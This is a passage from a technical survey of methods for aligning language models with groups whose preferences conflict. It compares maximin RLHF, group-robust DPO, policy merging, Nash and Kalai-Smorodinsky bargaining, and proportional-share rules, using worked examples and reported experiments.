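The most striking contrast is between win rates of 60.0% and 45.1% for the group that wanted doctoral-level answers. But the MaxMin-RLHF model appears to have learned from an even mix of users, so the two models differ in their data as well as their training rule. Against the pooled model trained on an even mix, the gain is 8 points. With 50 prompts and one verdict on each, a win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, and the difference between two win rates about 10, so either gap on its own could be due to chance. MaxMin-RLHF did beat the evenly trained pooled model for all six groups, by about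 3 points on average. This is mild evidence of a small benefit when both groups supply plenty of data, but it doesn't show whether the method helps a group that supplies little.

The groups were also less opposed than their instructions suggest. If two judges disagreed about every response, their win rates would add up to 100%. MaxMin-RLHF's win rates add up to 110–118% for each pair, so training must have improved some responses by both groups' standards.

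### When the worst-served group is also small

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities. The minority's score under MaxMin-RLHF fell as its share of the data shrank, and the minority needed about 20% of the data to score nearly as well as the majority. This happens because a reward model trained only on a group's own $N_g$ comparisons has an error roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{N_g}$. A group that supplies 1% of the comparisons gets a reward model with about ten times the error that the full dataset would allow. Maximin makes this error matter more because it trains the policy on the unreliable reward whenever the small group looks worst off.

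SharedRep-RLHF lets the groups share most of what they learn. It writes group $g$'s reward as

$$r_g(x,y) = \phi(x,y)^{\top} B\, w_g,$$

where $\phi$ is a long list of features that a frozen language model computes for the prompt and response. The matrix $B$, which is the same for all groups, condenses them into a few traits, and $w_g$ sets how much each trait counts for the group. One trait might correspond roughly to brevity and another to correctness. Everybody's comparisons help to learn $B$, so a small group's own data only have to determine a few weights. Policy training then maximises the lowest group reward as before, after subtracting a term for uncertainty.

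Mukherjee and colleagues state a guarantee in which every group's error shrinks with the size of the whole dataset. This is too optimistic for very small groups, because only a group's own comparisons provide information about its weights. If a group supplied none, any weights for it would fit the data equally well. Their estimate of how much data maximin needs relies on the mistaken claim that the worst-off group is always the one whose ideal policy is most random. Subtracting 1 from all of a group's utilities can make it the worst off without changing its ideal policy.

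The experiments used formulas to generate the preferences. For film reviews, the majority wanted brevity, while the minority's score was 70% positive sentiment and 30% brevity. For school maths problems, both groups gave correctness a weight of 20%, but otherwise the majority wanted short answers and the minority wanted explanations through guiding questions. The table gives the minority's average score. Models trained on the true formulas scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on maths.

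| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, SharedRep-RLHF | Maths, MaxMin-RLHF | Maths, SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Mukherjee and colleagues report that SharedRep-RLHF improves win rate by up to 20%, meaning 20 percentage points, from 4.9% to 25.3% on maths with a 5% minority. Win rate is measured against the model trained on the true formulas, so 50% would mean parity, and SharedRep-RLHF is still far below that. Separate rewards did better on maths when the minority was 15% or 20%. Sharing may help most when a group has too little data to learn from alone, and may hurt performance once the group has enough.

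MaxMin-RLHF scored lower on maths with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority, which is also odd because the larger group had five times as much data. The published margins of about 0.003 are far too small to explain this. Chance differences between training runs probably affect the scores a good deal, so part of the 20-point gain may be luck. The advantage on film reviews is more convincing because it appears at every minority share tested.

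### Reweighting comparisons instead of learning rewards

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, do without reward models. (The initials of Group Robust Preference Optimization also denote Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common reinforcement learning method in which a "group" is a set of responses to one prompt.) Their method builds on DPO, which rearranges the formula for the best KL-penalised policy so that the policy itself supplies the rewards:

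$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a constant for each prompt}.$$

With these rewards, group $g$'s loss $\mathcal{L}_g(\pi)$ is the average Bradley-Terry loss on its comparisons. Training adjusts the policy $\pi$ to minimize the highest group loss, $\min_\pi \max_g \mathcal{L}_g(\pi)$.

At each step, the algorithm draws one comparison at random, computes its loss $\ell$, and raises the weight of the group it came from:

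$$\lambda_g \leftarrow \lambda_g \exp(s\,\ell/\rho_g).$$

Here $s$ is a step size and $\rho_g$ is the group's share of the data. The algorithm rescales the weights to add up to 1, then updates the policy on the same comparison, multiplying the update by $\lambda_g/\rho_g$. Dividing by $\rho_g$ compensates for a small group's comparisons coming up less often. The weights reflect all the losses so far, so they shift gradually, whereas MaxMin-RLHF jumps from one group to another.

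Ramesh and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2B, a small open model, using answers to opinion surveys from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They replaced the logistic loss with a squared loss, which is less likely to push the model towards always giving the preferred answer. For each question, they treated a country's most popular answer as the preferred response and a random alternative as the rejected one. Averaged over five runs, reweighting reduced the highest loss among the five countries and raised the lowest accuracy.

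The algorithm gave more weight to the two countries whose answers the model initially predicted worst. If the results follow the order in which Ramesh and colleagues list the countries, these were Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most data of the five countries. The worst-served group is therefore not necessarily the smallest. Similarly, in simulations where groups differed in difficulty as well as size, reweighting by loss did better than weighting by size alone.

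Every prompt in the survey experiment named the country, so the model could answer each country differently. An unrestricted policy could then serve each country as well as a policy trained for that country alone. Ramesh and colleagues show that when the prompt names the group, applying maximin to the reward-maximisation step does not change the best policy. Their experiment tests whether a real model learns some groups' answers less well than others', not how it should choose a default when groups disagree. They also say that the method offers little benefit when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn, and can lower average performance to help the worst-off group.

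### Why the highest loss need not mean the lowest welfare

A careless group keeps a high loss even when the model predicts its choices as well as possible, and the squared loss makes this worse. If people choose the response they like better with probability $p$, the lowest achievable squared loss is $p(1-p)/\beta^2$. This minimum is almost four times as high for a group that is consistent 75% of the time as for one that is consistent 95% of the time. With the logistic loss, it is less than three times as high. More data may not help, since *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that preferences are inherently noisy. The survey experiment removed much of this noise by always making a country's most popular answer the winner, but this also discarded the views of everybody who chose another answer.

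A group can also have a low loss and still be badly served. Suppose its members dislike every response in the dataset but rank them consistently. The model can learn to predict those rankings almost perfectly, and training then shifts to other groups. People with traditional values are at risk of this because the models that Zhang and colleagues tested rarely gave responses that expressed those values.

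MaxMin-RLHF has an advantage here because it estimates rewards for the model's current responses. But those estimates also depend on how consistently people choose, so a group that chooses carelessly can still look worse off than it is.

### Combining policies that already exist

Retraining a model for one group after another is expensive. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, start with a separate policy $\pi_g$ for each group, all trained from the same reference policy with the same $\beta$, and combine them as a weighted geometric mean, $\pi \propto \prod_g \pi_g^{\lambda_g}$. This is the form that the best policy for a weighted sum of rewards already takes. What remains is to find the weights, which the method does by minimising

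$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log \sum_y \prod_g \pi_g(y \mid x)^{\lambda_g}\Big].$$

The sum measures how much the policies overlap. It is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they mostly produce different responses. The algorithm estimates the sum from responses sampled from the reference policy. It adjusts only one number per group, so the language models need no further training.

Wang and colleagues present this as a cheaper route to maximin, but it solves a slightly different problem. To put rewards on a shared scale, they first replace each reward $r_g$ with

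$$r_g(x,y) - \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\exp(r_g(x,z)/\beta)\big].$$

The subtracted term is the highest KL-penalised reward that any policy could earn from group $g$ on that prompt, which is what the group's own policy $\pi_g$ earns. The method therefore minimises the largest alignment gap, which is minimax regret with a KL penalty. The gap for group $g$ also equals $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_g)$, so the method picks the policy $\pi$ that minimises the largest KL divergence from $\pi$ to any group's own policy. Adding a constant to a group's reward no longer changes the result, but rescaling the reward still can, as with any regret rule.

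In the main test, three goals for an assistant stood in for groups: being helpful, harmless and humorous. Wang and colleagues used the open model Qwen 2.5-7B, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged the responses against those of the original model. With $\beta = 0.5$, the lowest of the three win rates was 53.1% for their method, 50.0% for an equally weighted combination known as Reward Soups, and 46.1% for MaxMin-RLHF. With $\beta = 0.1$, the lowest win rates were 46.3%, 44.8% and 44.6%, in the same order, and all three combined models did worse than the original model in helpfulness. The MaxMin-RLHF baseline relied on ready-made reward models that the other methods didn't use, so the results do not isolate the effect of the combining rule.

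Combining the groups' policies this way reduces training, but the developer then has to keep every policy in memory and find new weights whenever a group is added. Language models write responses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so multiplying the policies' probabilities at each token only approximates the geometric mean for whole responses.

### How worst-group training fails

If the developer divides people into the wrong groups, maximin may protect nobody. Suppose the developer in the three-response example knows only which of two regions each user lives in, and both regions have the same 60–40 mix of tastes. A then gives each region an average utility of 0.6, B gives 0.4 and C gives 0.56. Maximin over regions chooses A, and group 2 gets nothing. The reported minimum of 0.6 looks better than the 0.545 that maximin achieves with the right groups. The developer could not detect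 the problem from the training figures, and would have to check how much people within each region disagree or break down the results by other characteristics.

Clustering by choices avoids depending on labels, but the developer still has to guess the number of clusters. If the guess is too low, a small minority can end up in a larger cluster, where pooling again lets the majority's preferences outweigh its own.

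A correctly identified group can still be too small to learn from. Its reward model then fits the training comparisons well but predicts poorly on new ones. During policy training, the group's learned reward keeps rising while its members like the responses less. Reweighting can make this worse. In Group Robust Preference Optimization, a comparison from a group with 1% of the data can count up to 100 times as much as it would without weights, so a few mistakes can noticeably affect the policy.

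A group may be noisy if its weight keeps growing while its loss stays flat. Suppose two groups' losses have fallen as low as they can, to 0.56 for a careless group and 0.20 for a consistent one. If the weights start equal and the step size $s$ is 0.01, the careless group will have about 97% of the weight after 1,000 updates. If both groups share one default policy, that policy will then follow the careless group's preferences almost exclusively.

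*Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes this sensitivity to outliers as a known weakness of worst-case training and cites a method that discards some of the examples with the highest losses. This is risky for preference data, because the discarded examples may come from a minority that really does disagree. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) instead divides each cluster's rewards by their spread within that cluster, which strengthens the updates for clusters with little variation and weakens those for noisy ones. This assumes that a wide spread is noise, but it could also mean that people care a lot. The method also needs a warm-up period, because a spread close to zero early in training would make the updates extremely large.

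Oscillation comes from the maximin rule itself. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) explains that the worst-case weights for any fixed model fall on a single group, so a tiny change in the model can move all the weight to another. Suppose a developer ran each phase of training to completion in the three-response example, with $\beta = 0.1$. Group 2 is slightly worse off under the reference policy, so the first phase would serve group 2 and produce a model that gives B 99% of the time. The second phase would serve group 1 and produce a model that gives A 98% of the time, and so on. The compromise C would never appear in more than 2% of responses.

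In practice, two groups' scores would rise and fall in turn, and which group benefits would depend on which saved version is released. The convergence proof by Ramesh and colleagues covers only the average of the policy's parameters over all steps, and only for simple policies, such as a language model in which training changes just the final layer. It therefore does not rule out such swings in the last version.

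Small steps help, and so does replacing the minimum with a smooth approximation. *RVPO* (2026) uses such a soft minimum to balance several reward objectives. Applied to the average utilities of $G$ groups, it would be

$$-\frac{1}{k}\log\Big(\frac{1}{G}\sum_g e^{-k\,U_g(\pi)}\Big),$$

which approaches the plain average as $k$ falls to zero and the minimum as $k$ grows. Each group's weight is proportional to $e^{-kU_g}$. For a model that always gives C, $k = 10$ puts 73% of the weight on group 2 rather than all of it. Without a KL penalty, the best lottery gives C 93% of the time and B 7%, so group 1 gets 0.555 and group 2 gets 0.537. The worst-off group thus loses less than 0.01 compared with exact maximin. *RVPO* itself applies the formula to each response separately, however. With groups in place of objectives, a large $k$ would then approximate the version of maximin that takes the minimum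 before averaging and sees no value in randomising.

### Tests with real annotators

Real preference datasets often lack the clear group boundaries and unlimited data that researchers can give simulated groups. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many come from very small pools of annotators, such as the 28 whom Peking University hired for one safety dataset. PRISM, a public dataset with much more detail about its participants, contains ratings of chatbot responses by 1,500 people in 75 countries. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), two of those countries have samples of 300 people each, chosen to match the census. The other countries average about a dozen people each.

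Several projects in 2026 used these data for goals other than maximin. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) weights PRISM's raters by sortition, the random selection of a panel whose make-up mirrors the population. This corrects for who signed up, but a group that is small in the population still gets little weight in training. *MixDPO* (2026) models how strongly people prefer one response to another. It also breaks down its PRISM results by age, gender, education and employment, which is a useful check for any worst-group method. *PRISM-X* studies how to adapt models to individual users, with real and simulated people.

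A worst-group test with real annotators would need many judgements from every group. Measuring one group's win rate to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes almost 400 independent judgements. Taking the minimum over several groups makes errors more likely, because the lowest measured win rate tends to be one that chance has pushed down. If ten groups all had a true win rate of 50% and each supplied 50 judgements, the lowest measured win rate would be about 39% on average.

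## Bargaining solutions and shares in proportion to group size

Both the weighted sum and maximin over groups need utilities measured in the same unit, and maximin can also make almost everyone else much worse off for a tiny gain to the worst-off group. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule that avoids both problems. In his setup, the parties can agree on any feasible outcome, and each gets a fixed result if they fail to agree.

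### Nash's product and its axioms

Let $d_g$ be the utility that group $g$ gets without an agreement. These fallback utilities together form the disagreement point. Nash's bargaining solution maximises the product of the groups' gains over it:

$$\max_{\pi} \prod_g \big(U_g(\pi) - d_g\big), \qquad U_g(\pi) > d_g \text{ for every group}.$$

*S2T-RLHF* (2026), which applies the solution to language-model training, lists the four axioms that together determine it uniquely. Pareto efficiency means no group could gain without another losing. Symmetry means groups with identical possibilities and fallbacks get the same utility. Scale invariance means changing the zero or unit of one group's utilities does not change the chosen policy. Independence of irrelevant alternatives means removing options that were not chosen does not change the choice, as long as the disagreement point stays the same.

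The three-response example shows how the axioms lead to a product. Suppose both fallbacks are zero, as if failing to agree meant a worthless reply. C then has a product of $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.30$, the highest of any lottery. If we divide group 1's utilities by 0.6 and group 2's by 0.5, C is worth 1 to each group, A is worth 1.67 to group 1, and B is worth 2 to group 2, so no lottery gives the two groups a total above 2. If every pair of nonnegative utilities with a total of at most 2 were available, the groups' positions would be identical, and symmetry and Pareto efficiency would require (1, 1). Real lotteries produce only some of these pairs, but (1, 1) is one of them, so it is still the choice by independence. By scale invariance, C is therefore the choice under the original utilities too.

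Maximizing the product also handles a tiny gain for a few users better than maximin does. When 99% of users would lose 0.58 so that 1% could gain 0.01, the majority's response D has a product of 0.27 and E has 0.10, even if the two groups count equally. The method works less well when a third group values A at 0.01 and everything else at zero. It then selects A two thirds of the time and B one third. Group 2 keeps a third of its best possible utility, compared with 1% under maximin, but the compromise C is never selected, because scale invariance makes the third group's 0.01 count as much as any other group's favourite. If the third group gets nothing from any response, every product is zero and the developer has to leave that group out.

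### Concessions and moving weights

Harsanyi connected Nash's formula to an older account of how people haggle. In 1930 the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen had described two sides who each weigh giving in against holding out and risking a breakdown. Suppose group 1 proposes lottery $p$ and group 2 proposes $q$. The highest risk of breakdown that group 1 would accept before giving in is

$$\frac{U_1(p) - U_1(q)}{U_1(p) - d_1},$$

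and group 2's limit has the same form. Zeuthen assumed that the side with the lower limit makes the next concession. In 1956 Harsanyi showed that this is always the side whose proposal has the smaller Nash product. With zero fallbacks, group 1's limit is lower when $1 - U_1(q)/U_1(p) < 1 - U_2(p)/U_2(q)$, which rearranges to $U_1(p)\,U_2(p) < U_1(q)\,U_2(q)$.

Suppose group 1 first proposes an even mix of A and C, worth (0.8, 0.25) to the two groups, and group 2 proposes an even mix of B and C, worth (0.3, 0.75). Group 1 would accept at most a 62.5% risk of breakdown and group 2 at most 66.7%, so group 1 concedes. If group 1 now proposes C, the limits fall to 50% for group 1 and 33% for group 2. Group 2 must then concede, and no counterproposal has a higher product of utilities than C.

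*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes a bargaining model in which two sides alternate offers and their patience determines the split. The result approaches Nash's symmetric solution as both sides become very patient. Groups that disagree about a chatbot's default reply don't bargain this way, and some sources of bargaining power, such as patience, have little to do with fairness.

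Harsanyi also used a link between the product and the weighted sum, and later built a theory of bargaining among many parties on it. Maximising a product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and the slope of $\log(U_g - d_g)$ is $1/(U_g - d_g)$. The Nash policy therefore maximises a weighted sum of utilities in which each group's weight is inversely proportional to its gain under that policy. At C the weights are in the ratio $1/0.6 : 1/0.5$, or 5 to 6. With those weights A scores 5, B and C both score 6, and each group's weighted gain at C is 3. As with maximin, the right weights alone do not identify the policy, because B and C tie.

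In training, a developer can estimate each group's average gain, weight the group's reward by the inverse of that gain, update the policy and repeat. If the disagreement point is the reference policy, every gain is zero at the start and the logarithm is undefined, so an earlier phase has to make all the gains positive. Even then, if a group's gain is small, a small error in estimating it can change the weights a lot.

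### Equal fractions of the possible gain

In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed replacing Nash's independence axiom. Their solution gives each group the same fraction of the largest gain it could get without pushing another group below its payoff at the disagreement point. When that point is (0, 0), each group's largest gain in the example is 1, so the solution is C with probability 10/11 and B with probability 1/11, which is also the maximin lottery.

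Their reason was monotonicity, the requirement that a group should not lose when its opportunities improve. Suppose a new response is worth 0.55 to group 1 and 0.8 to group 2. For any utility that group 2 demands, group 1 can now get at least as much as before. But Nash's solution moves from C to the new response, and group 1's utility falls from 0.6 to 0.55. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution mixes the new response with A in a ratio of 4 to 1, which gives both groups 0.64.

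The drawback is that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution depends on responses that the model never gives. If A became unavailable, group 1's largest possible gain would fall to 0.6. The model would then give C only two thirds of the time, and group 1's utility would fall from 0.545 to 0.4. Nash's solution would still be C.

The two rules also give different shares to a risk-averse agent. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* gives the example of two agents who divide a pie and get nothing if they disagree. One agent's utility equals its slice. The other agent is risk-averse, and its utility equals the square root of its slice. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first agent 61.8% of the pie, and the Nash solution gives it two thirds. Sen's objection that attitudes to risk need not measure welfare applies here too, since the risk-averse agent gets less pie for a reason unrelated to need.

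### Who sets the disagreement point

In a wage dispute, the fallback if talks fail might be a strike, but in preference training the developer has to choose the fallback. That choice can matter more than which bargaining rule the developer uses.

| What happens without agreement | Fallback utilities | Nash policy | Resulting utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worthless reply | 0, 0 | C | 0.60, 0.50 |
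| Uniform reference policy | 0.533, 0.5 | C 17/18, B 1/18 | 0.567, 0.528 |
| Coin toss between A and B | 0.5, 0.5 | C 11/12, B 1/12 | 0.55, 0.542 |
| A 60%, B 40% | 0.6, 0.4 | C 9/10, A 1/10 | 0.64, 0.45 |
| The majority's favourite | 1, 0 | A (no deal) | 1, 0 |

Under the uniform reference policy, group 2 already gets 0.5, as much as C would give it, so the bargain must put some probability on B. Nash's solution gives each group half of its maximum possible gain, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the same. If the fallback is A, group 1 has nothing to gain, so no bargain is possible.

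The reference policy is a natural fallback because it is what people would get without preference training. Using it also ensures that training leaves no group worse off on average. This guarantee is valuable if people already use the reference policy as a product. If nobody has used the model, it is hard to see why any group should have a claim to the starting point. The model's behavior comes from earlier training that no group agreed to, and a group that already likes this behavior has a strong fallback and can demand a better outcome.

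Using each group's real alternatives as the fallback would be a poor choice for a different reason. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) notes that players can strengthen their position by improving their disagreement point, so a group with several good rival chatbots would get more from the bargain than one that depends on this model. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) instead derives the fallback from the training problem. The method first finds an equilibrium in which the objectives compete, then maximises the product of improvements on it. This removes the developer's discretion over the fallback, but with groups of people it would give more to whichever group does best when the groups compete.

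### From the sum to the minimum

The sum, the product and the minimum belong to one family. If $v_g = U_g - d_g$ is group $g$'s gain and there are $G$ groups, the power mean with parameter $\alpha \le 1$ is

$$W_\alpha = \Big(\frac{1}{G}\sum_g v_g^{\alpha}\Big)^{1/\alpha}.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the power mean is the average. As $\alpha$ approaches zero it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks policies as the Nash product does, and as $\alpha$ falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. Lowering $\alpha$ gives more weight to small gains for worse-off groups. If one group has half the utility of another, a small gain for it counts $2^{1-\alpha}$ times as much as the same gain for the other group.

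| $\alpha$ | Weight on a group with half the utility | Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | C | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| 0 | 2 | C | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| −1 | 4 | C 95%, B 5% | 0.573 | 0.523 |
| −5 | 64 | C 92%, B 8% | 0.555 | 0.538 |
| −∞ | Unlimited | C 91%, B 9% | 0.545 | 0.545 |

Zhong and colleagues cite a theorem showing that only this family satisfies a set of six axioms. One is that doubling everyone's utility should not change the ranking. Another, the Pigou-Dalton principle, favours moving utility from a better-off party to a worse-off one. The axioms do not determine $\alpha$, so the developer must still decide how much priority the worse-off group should have.

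### Learning the rewards for a bargain

Zhong and colleagues study how much preference data these objectives require. They assume that the developer knows which party made each comparison and that each party's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. They also assume that every reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, and that the parties' weights depend on a much smaller number $r$ of common traits, as in SharedRep-RLHF. The compared responses must vary in every feature, and the parties' tastes must together cover all the traits.

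Their method fits all the rewards together and calculates a margin of error for them. It then scores each policy by the lowest Nash product consistent with that margin and picks the policy with the highest score. This caution steers the model away from responses about which the data say little. With $M$ parties and $n$ comparisons from each, the shortfall from the best policy is at most of the order of

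$$C\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\Big(r^2 + \frac{d\,r^2\log d}{M} + \log\frac{M}{\delta}\Big)},$$

where $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and $C$ is large if the data rarely cover the responses that matter. The middle term is the cost of learning the common traits, which the parties share. With enough parties, each needs roughly $r^2$ comparisons instead of a number that grows with $d$. Zhong and colleagues also prove that no method can do better than order $C\sqrt{r/n}$ in the worst case.

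The bound has the same form for the sum and for the minimum, so the amount of data needed gives little reason to prefer one objective. (The first version of the paper called the last objective leximin, but what it maximises is simply the lowest utility.)

The choice of zero point matters more. In the first version, each party's zero was the lowest reward that any response could earn for the prompt. This keeps the solution scale-invariant, but the developer has to estimate rewards for the worst responses too. The current version normalises rewards with a fixed constant, whose value can affect which policy is best. If a developer adds 1 to all the utilities in the example and then multiplies them, C is still best, but if the developer halves group 2's utilities before adding 1, the best policy becomes an even mix of A and C. A very large constant makes the product behave almost exactly like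 the unweighted sum.

Zhong and colleagues tested the method on 24 simulated parties in three clusters, with three prompts and nine possible responses to each. It came closer to the best Nash product than fitting each party's reward separately did. Pooling all the comparisons fell far short of the best product even with plenty of data. The policies trained for the product also had higher average and lowest utilities than the pooled ones. But the test allowed only policies that always give the same response to a prompt. In the three-response example, the equally weighted sum, the product and the minimum all choose C under that restriction, so such a test may fail to show the differences between them.

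The little evidence from real people suggests the same thing. Zhong and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Bakker and colleagues in which the sum, the Nash product and leximin produced similar average ratings and similar results for the participants who dissented most. Zhong and colleagues think this similarity is particular to that data, and they object that the experiment ignored the zero point.

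### Nash weights in training and welfare weights in data collection

Most recent training methods that use Nash's solution apply it to objectives, such as accuracy and brevity, instead of groups of people. Nash-MTL, which Navon and colleagues published in 2022, treats each small change to the model as a bargain between objectives, with no change as the disagreement point. If $\nabla_i$ is the direction in which objective $i$ improves fastest, the method picks the update $\Delta$ of limited length that maximises $\sum_i \log(\nabla_i \cdot \Delta)$. An objective that is barely improving gets a large weight.

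In principle every objective then improves at every step, but this holds only for tiny steps and exact gradients, and real training has neither. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) compared Nash-MTL with eight other established methods on maths problems, training for accuracy, brevity and clarity. On the small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B, Nash-MTL made answers shorter and clearer but less accurate, as did almost all the others. On Qwen3-1.7B, it improved all three. A developer should therefore compare each group's results with the starting model's and not rely on the bargaining formula.

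Developers can also use welfare weights to decide whose judgements to collect. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, consider a developer who lets an AI model guess most people's preferences from their profiles and has a budget for asking about only some of the comparisons. They define a person's utility as the accuracy of the training labels that represent that person's preferences, and combine these utilities using the power-mean family, with extra weight for a chosen group. At each step, their algorithm selects the question expected to raise total welfare most. In their main inequality-averse setting, $\alpha$ is −5 and they add 0.5 to each utility, so an equal improvement counts about 2.7 times as much for someone with a utility of 0.6 as for someone with 0.8.

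With true labels for 20% of comparisons, this setting closed 75–86% of the gap in predictive performance between training on AI guesses alone and training on true labels alone. The policy experiments used synthetic people, so asking a person meant looking up a stored answer. Accuracy is easier to compare between people than satisfaction. But like training for the group with the highest loss, this approach directs effort toward people who choose almost at random, which cannot help them.

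### Inferring group sizes from comparisons

Nash's symmetric solution counts every group equally, whatever its size. Raising each group's gain to the power of its share $\rho_g$ gives larger groups more weight. In the example, the product becomes $U_1^{0.6}\,U_2^{0.4}$, which is again highest at C. If A and B were the only responses, the product would be highest when the model gave A 60% of the time and B 40%.

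Repeated retraining can also move a model towards maximising the weighted Nash product when no developer has chosen that objective. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) studies models retrained repeatedly on outputs selected by two groups with different preferences. If the groups' favoured outputs are far enough apart, the long-run mixture of outputs approaches the one that maximises the weighted Nash product. In simulations with well-separated outputs, the final proportions of the two kinds of output matched the weights of the two preferences.

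Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, aim for proportional shares directly and without group labels. Their complaint about standard methods is that a tiny majority can take everything. If 50.1% of people prefer one of two responses, pooled training without a KL penalty always gives that response, and so does a maximal lottery, the target of Nash learning from human feedback. (That method takes its name from Nash's equilibrium and has nothing to do with his bargaining solution.)

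Kim and colleagues group people by their favourite response. Their main axiom, population-proportional alignment, requires the probability of each response to be at least some positive fraction of the share of people who like it best. They add three more axioms. Moving a response up in people's rankings must not make it less likely. If everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response must be at least as likely. The third limits how over-represented a group can become by misreporting its preferences.

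Picking a random person and giving their favourite response would satisfy all four axioms, with exactly proportional shares. But we cannot work out how many people have each favourite from pairwise comparisons. In the example, 60% of people rank the responses A, C, B and 40% rank them B, C, A, so C is nobody's favourite. The pooled comparisons would be identical if 20% ranked them A, C, B, 40% ranked them C, A, B and 40% ranked them B, A, C, but C would then be the favourite of 40%.

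Comparisons do put a ceiling on each share. People whose favourite is $y$ choose it every time, so their share cannot exceed its worst result against any other response:

$$u(y) = \min_{z \ne y} P(y \succ z).$$

The algorithm sets each response's probability in proportion to this ceiling. In the example, the ceilings are 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.4 for C, which add up to 1.4, so the policy gives A 3/7 of the time and B and C 2/7 each. Every response is then guaranteed at least $1/1.4$, or 71%, of its proportional share, whichever population produced the data. With two responses, the ceilings add up to 1 and the shares are exact. With $m$ responses, no method that uses only pairwise comparisons can guarantee every response more than $2/m$ of its share, so the worst-case guarantee is weak when there are many responses.

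A developer who wants to give majority opinion more weight can multiply each ceiling by $e^{\kappa u(y)}$ before rescaling. With $\kappa = 10$, the example's policy gives A about 85% of the time. As $\kappa$ grows, the policy gets closer to always giving the Condorcet winner when there is one. No rule can always give the Condorcet winner and also guarantee every group a positive fraction of its share, because if two groups split 51–49 between two responses, always giving the winner leaves the smaller group with nothing.

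Near-copies of a response distort the ceilings, which is a serious weakness in a method meant for language models. If the model can phrase A in two ways that people choose between at random, each version has a ceiling of 0.5. Their combined probability is then 56%, compared with 43% when A has only one phrasing.

Experiments by Kim and colleagues show a trade-off between proportionality and popularity. Using rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people, they measured how often people preferred a method's choice to a random film, and what fraction of its proportional share the worst-represented group received. People preferred the choice from pooled training 78% of the time and the choice from the maximal lottery 77% of the time, but both methods gave at least one group none of its share. People preferred the proportional method's choice 60% of the time, and every group received at least 49% of its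 share.

The results for Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, are less convincing. The table compares the proportional method with DPO, using simulated groups.

| Task | Win rate, proportional | Win rate, DPO | Lowest fraction of share, proportional | Lowest fraction of share, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite colour | 61.6% | 85.7% | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Level of expertise | 76.1% | 77.0% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
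| Friendly or unfriendly | 84.0% | 84.8% | 0.50 | 0.38 |

Choosing among the ten colours at random would guarantee every group at least 0.10 of its share, and the trained model fell slightly short of that. The other two tasks had only two groups, split 80–20, and the theory guarantees exact proportionality there, so the shortfall must come from training or measurement. Kim and colleagues say noise in GPT-4.1's sorting of responses into groups obscured part of the effect, and they describe the results as initial evidence.

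### What proportional shares cost

Even exact proportionality can waste utility. Giving A 60% of the time and B 40% is worth 0.6 to group 1 and 0.4 to group 2. Always giving C is worth 0.6 and 0.5, so group 2 gains and group 1 loses nothing. Kim and colleagues' algorithm would produce a policy worth 0.6 and 0.43, which is also worse for group 2 than always giving C and no better for group 1. Their Pareto axiom allows this because it compares single responses, and nobody ranks C above both A and B.

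The algorithm cannot correct this, because its data do not include how strongly people prefer one option to another. If C were worth only 0.1 to each group, the comparisons would be the same, but the 60–40 lottery would be much better for both groups than C. Proportional shares are a sensible precaution when a developer cannot tell whether the middle option is a good compromise. Asking a few questions about strength of preference could help more here than collecting many more comparisons.

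Proportionality also means something different for a chatbot than for a parliament, where each group gets its own representatives. Under the 60–40 lottery, a member of group 2 gets the other group's favourite answer 60% of the time. That may be acceptable for film suggestions, since people see many and can ignore some, but it is harder to defend when someone asks once for comfort after a loss.

When the developer has utilities for each group, the share-weighted Nash product protects small groups without this waste. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy that maximises it. A small step from $\pi^*$ towards any other policy $\pi'$ cannot raise the weighted sum of logarithms, so

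$$\sum_g \rho_g\,\frac{U_g(\pi') - d_g}{U_g(\pi^*) - d_g} \le 1.$$

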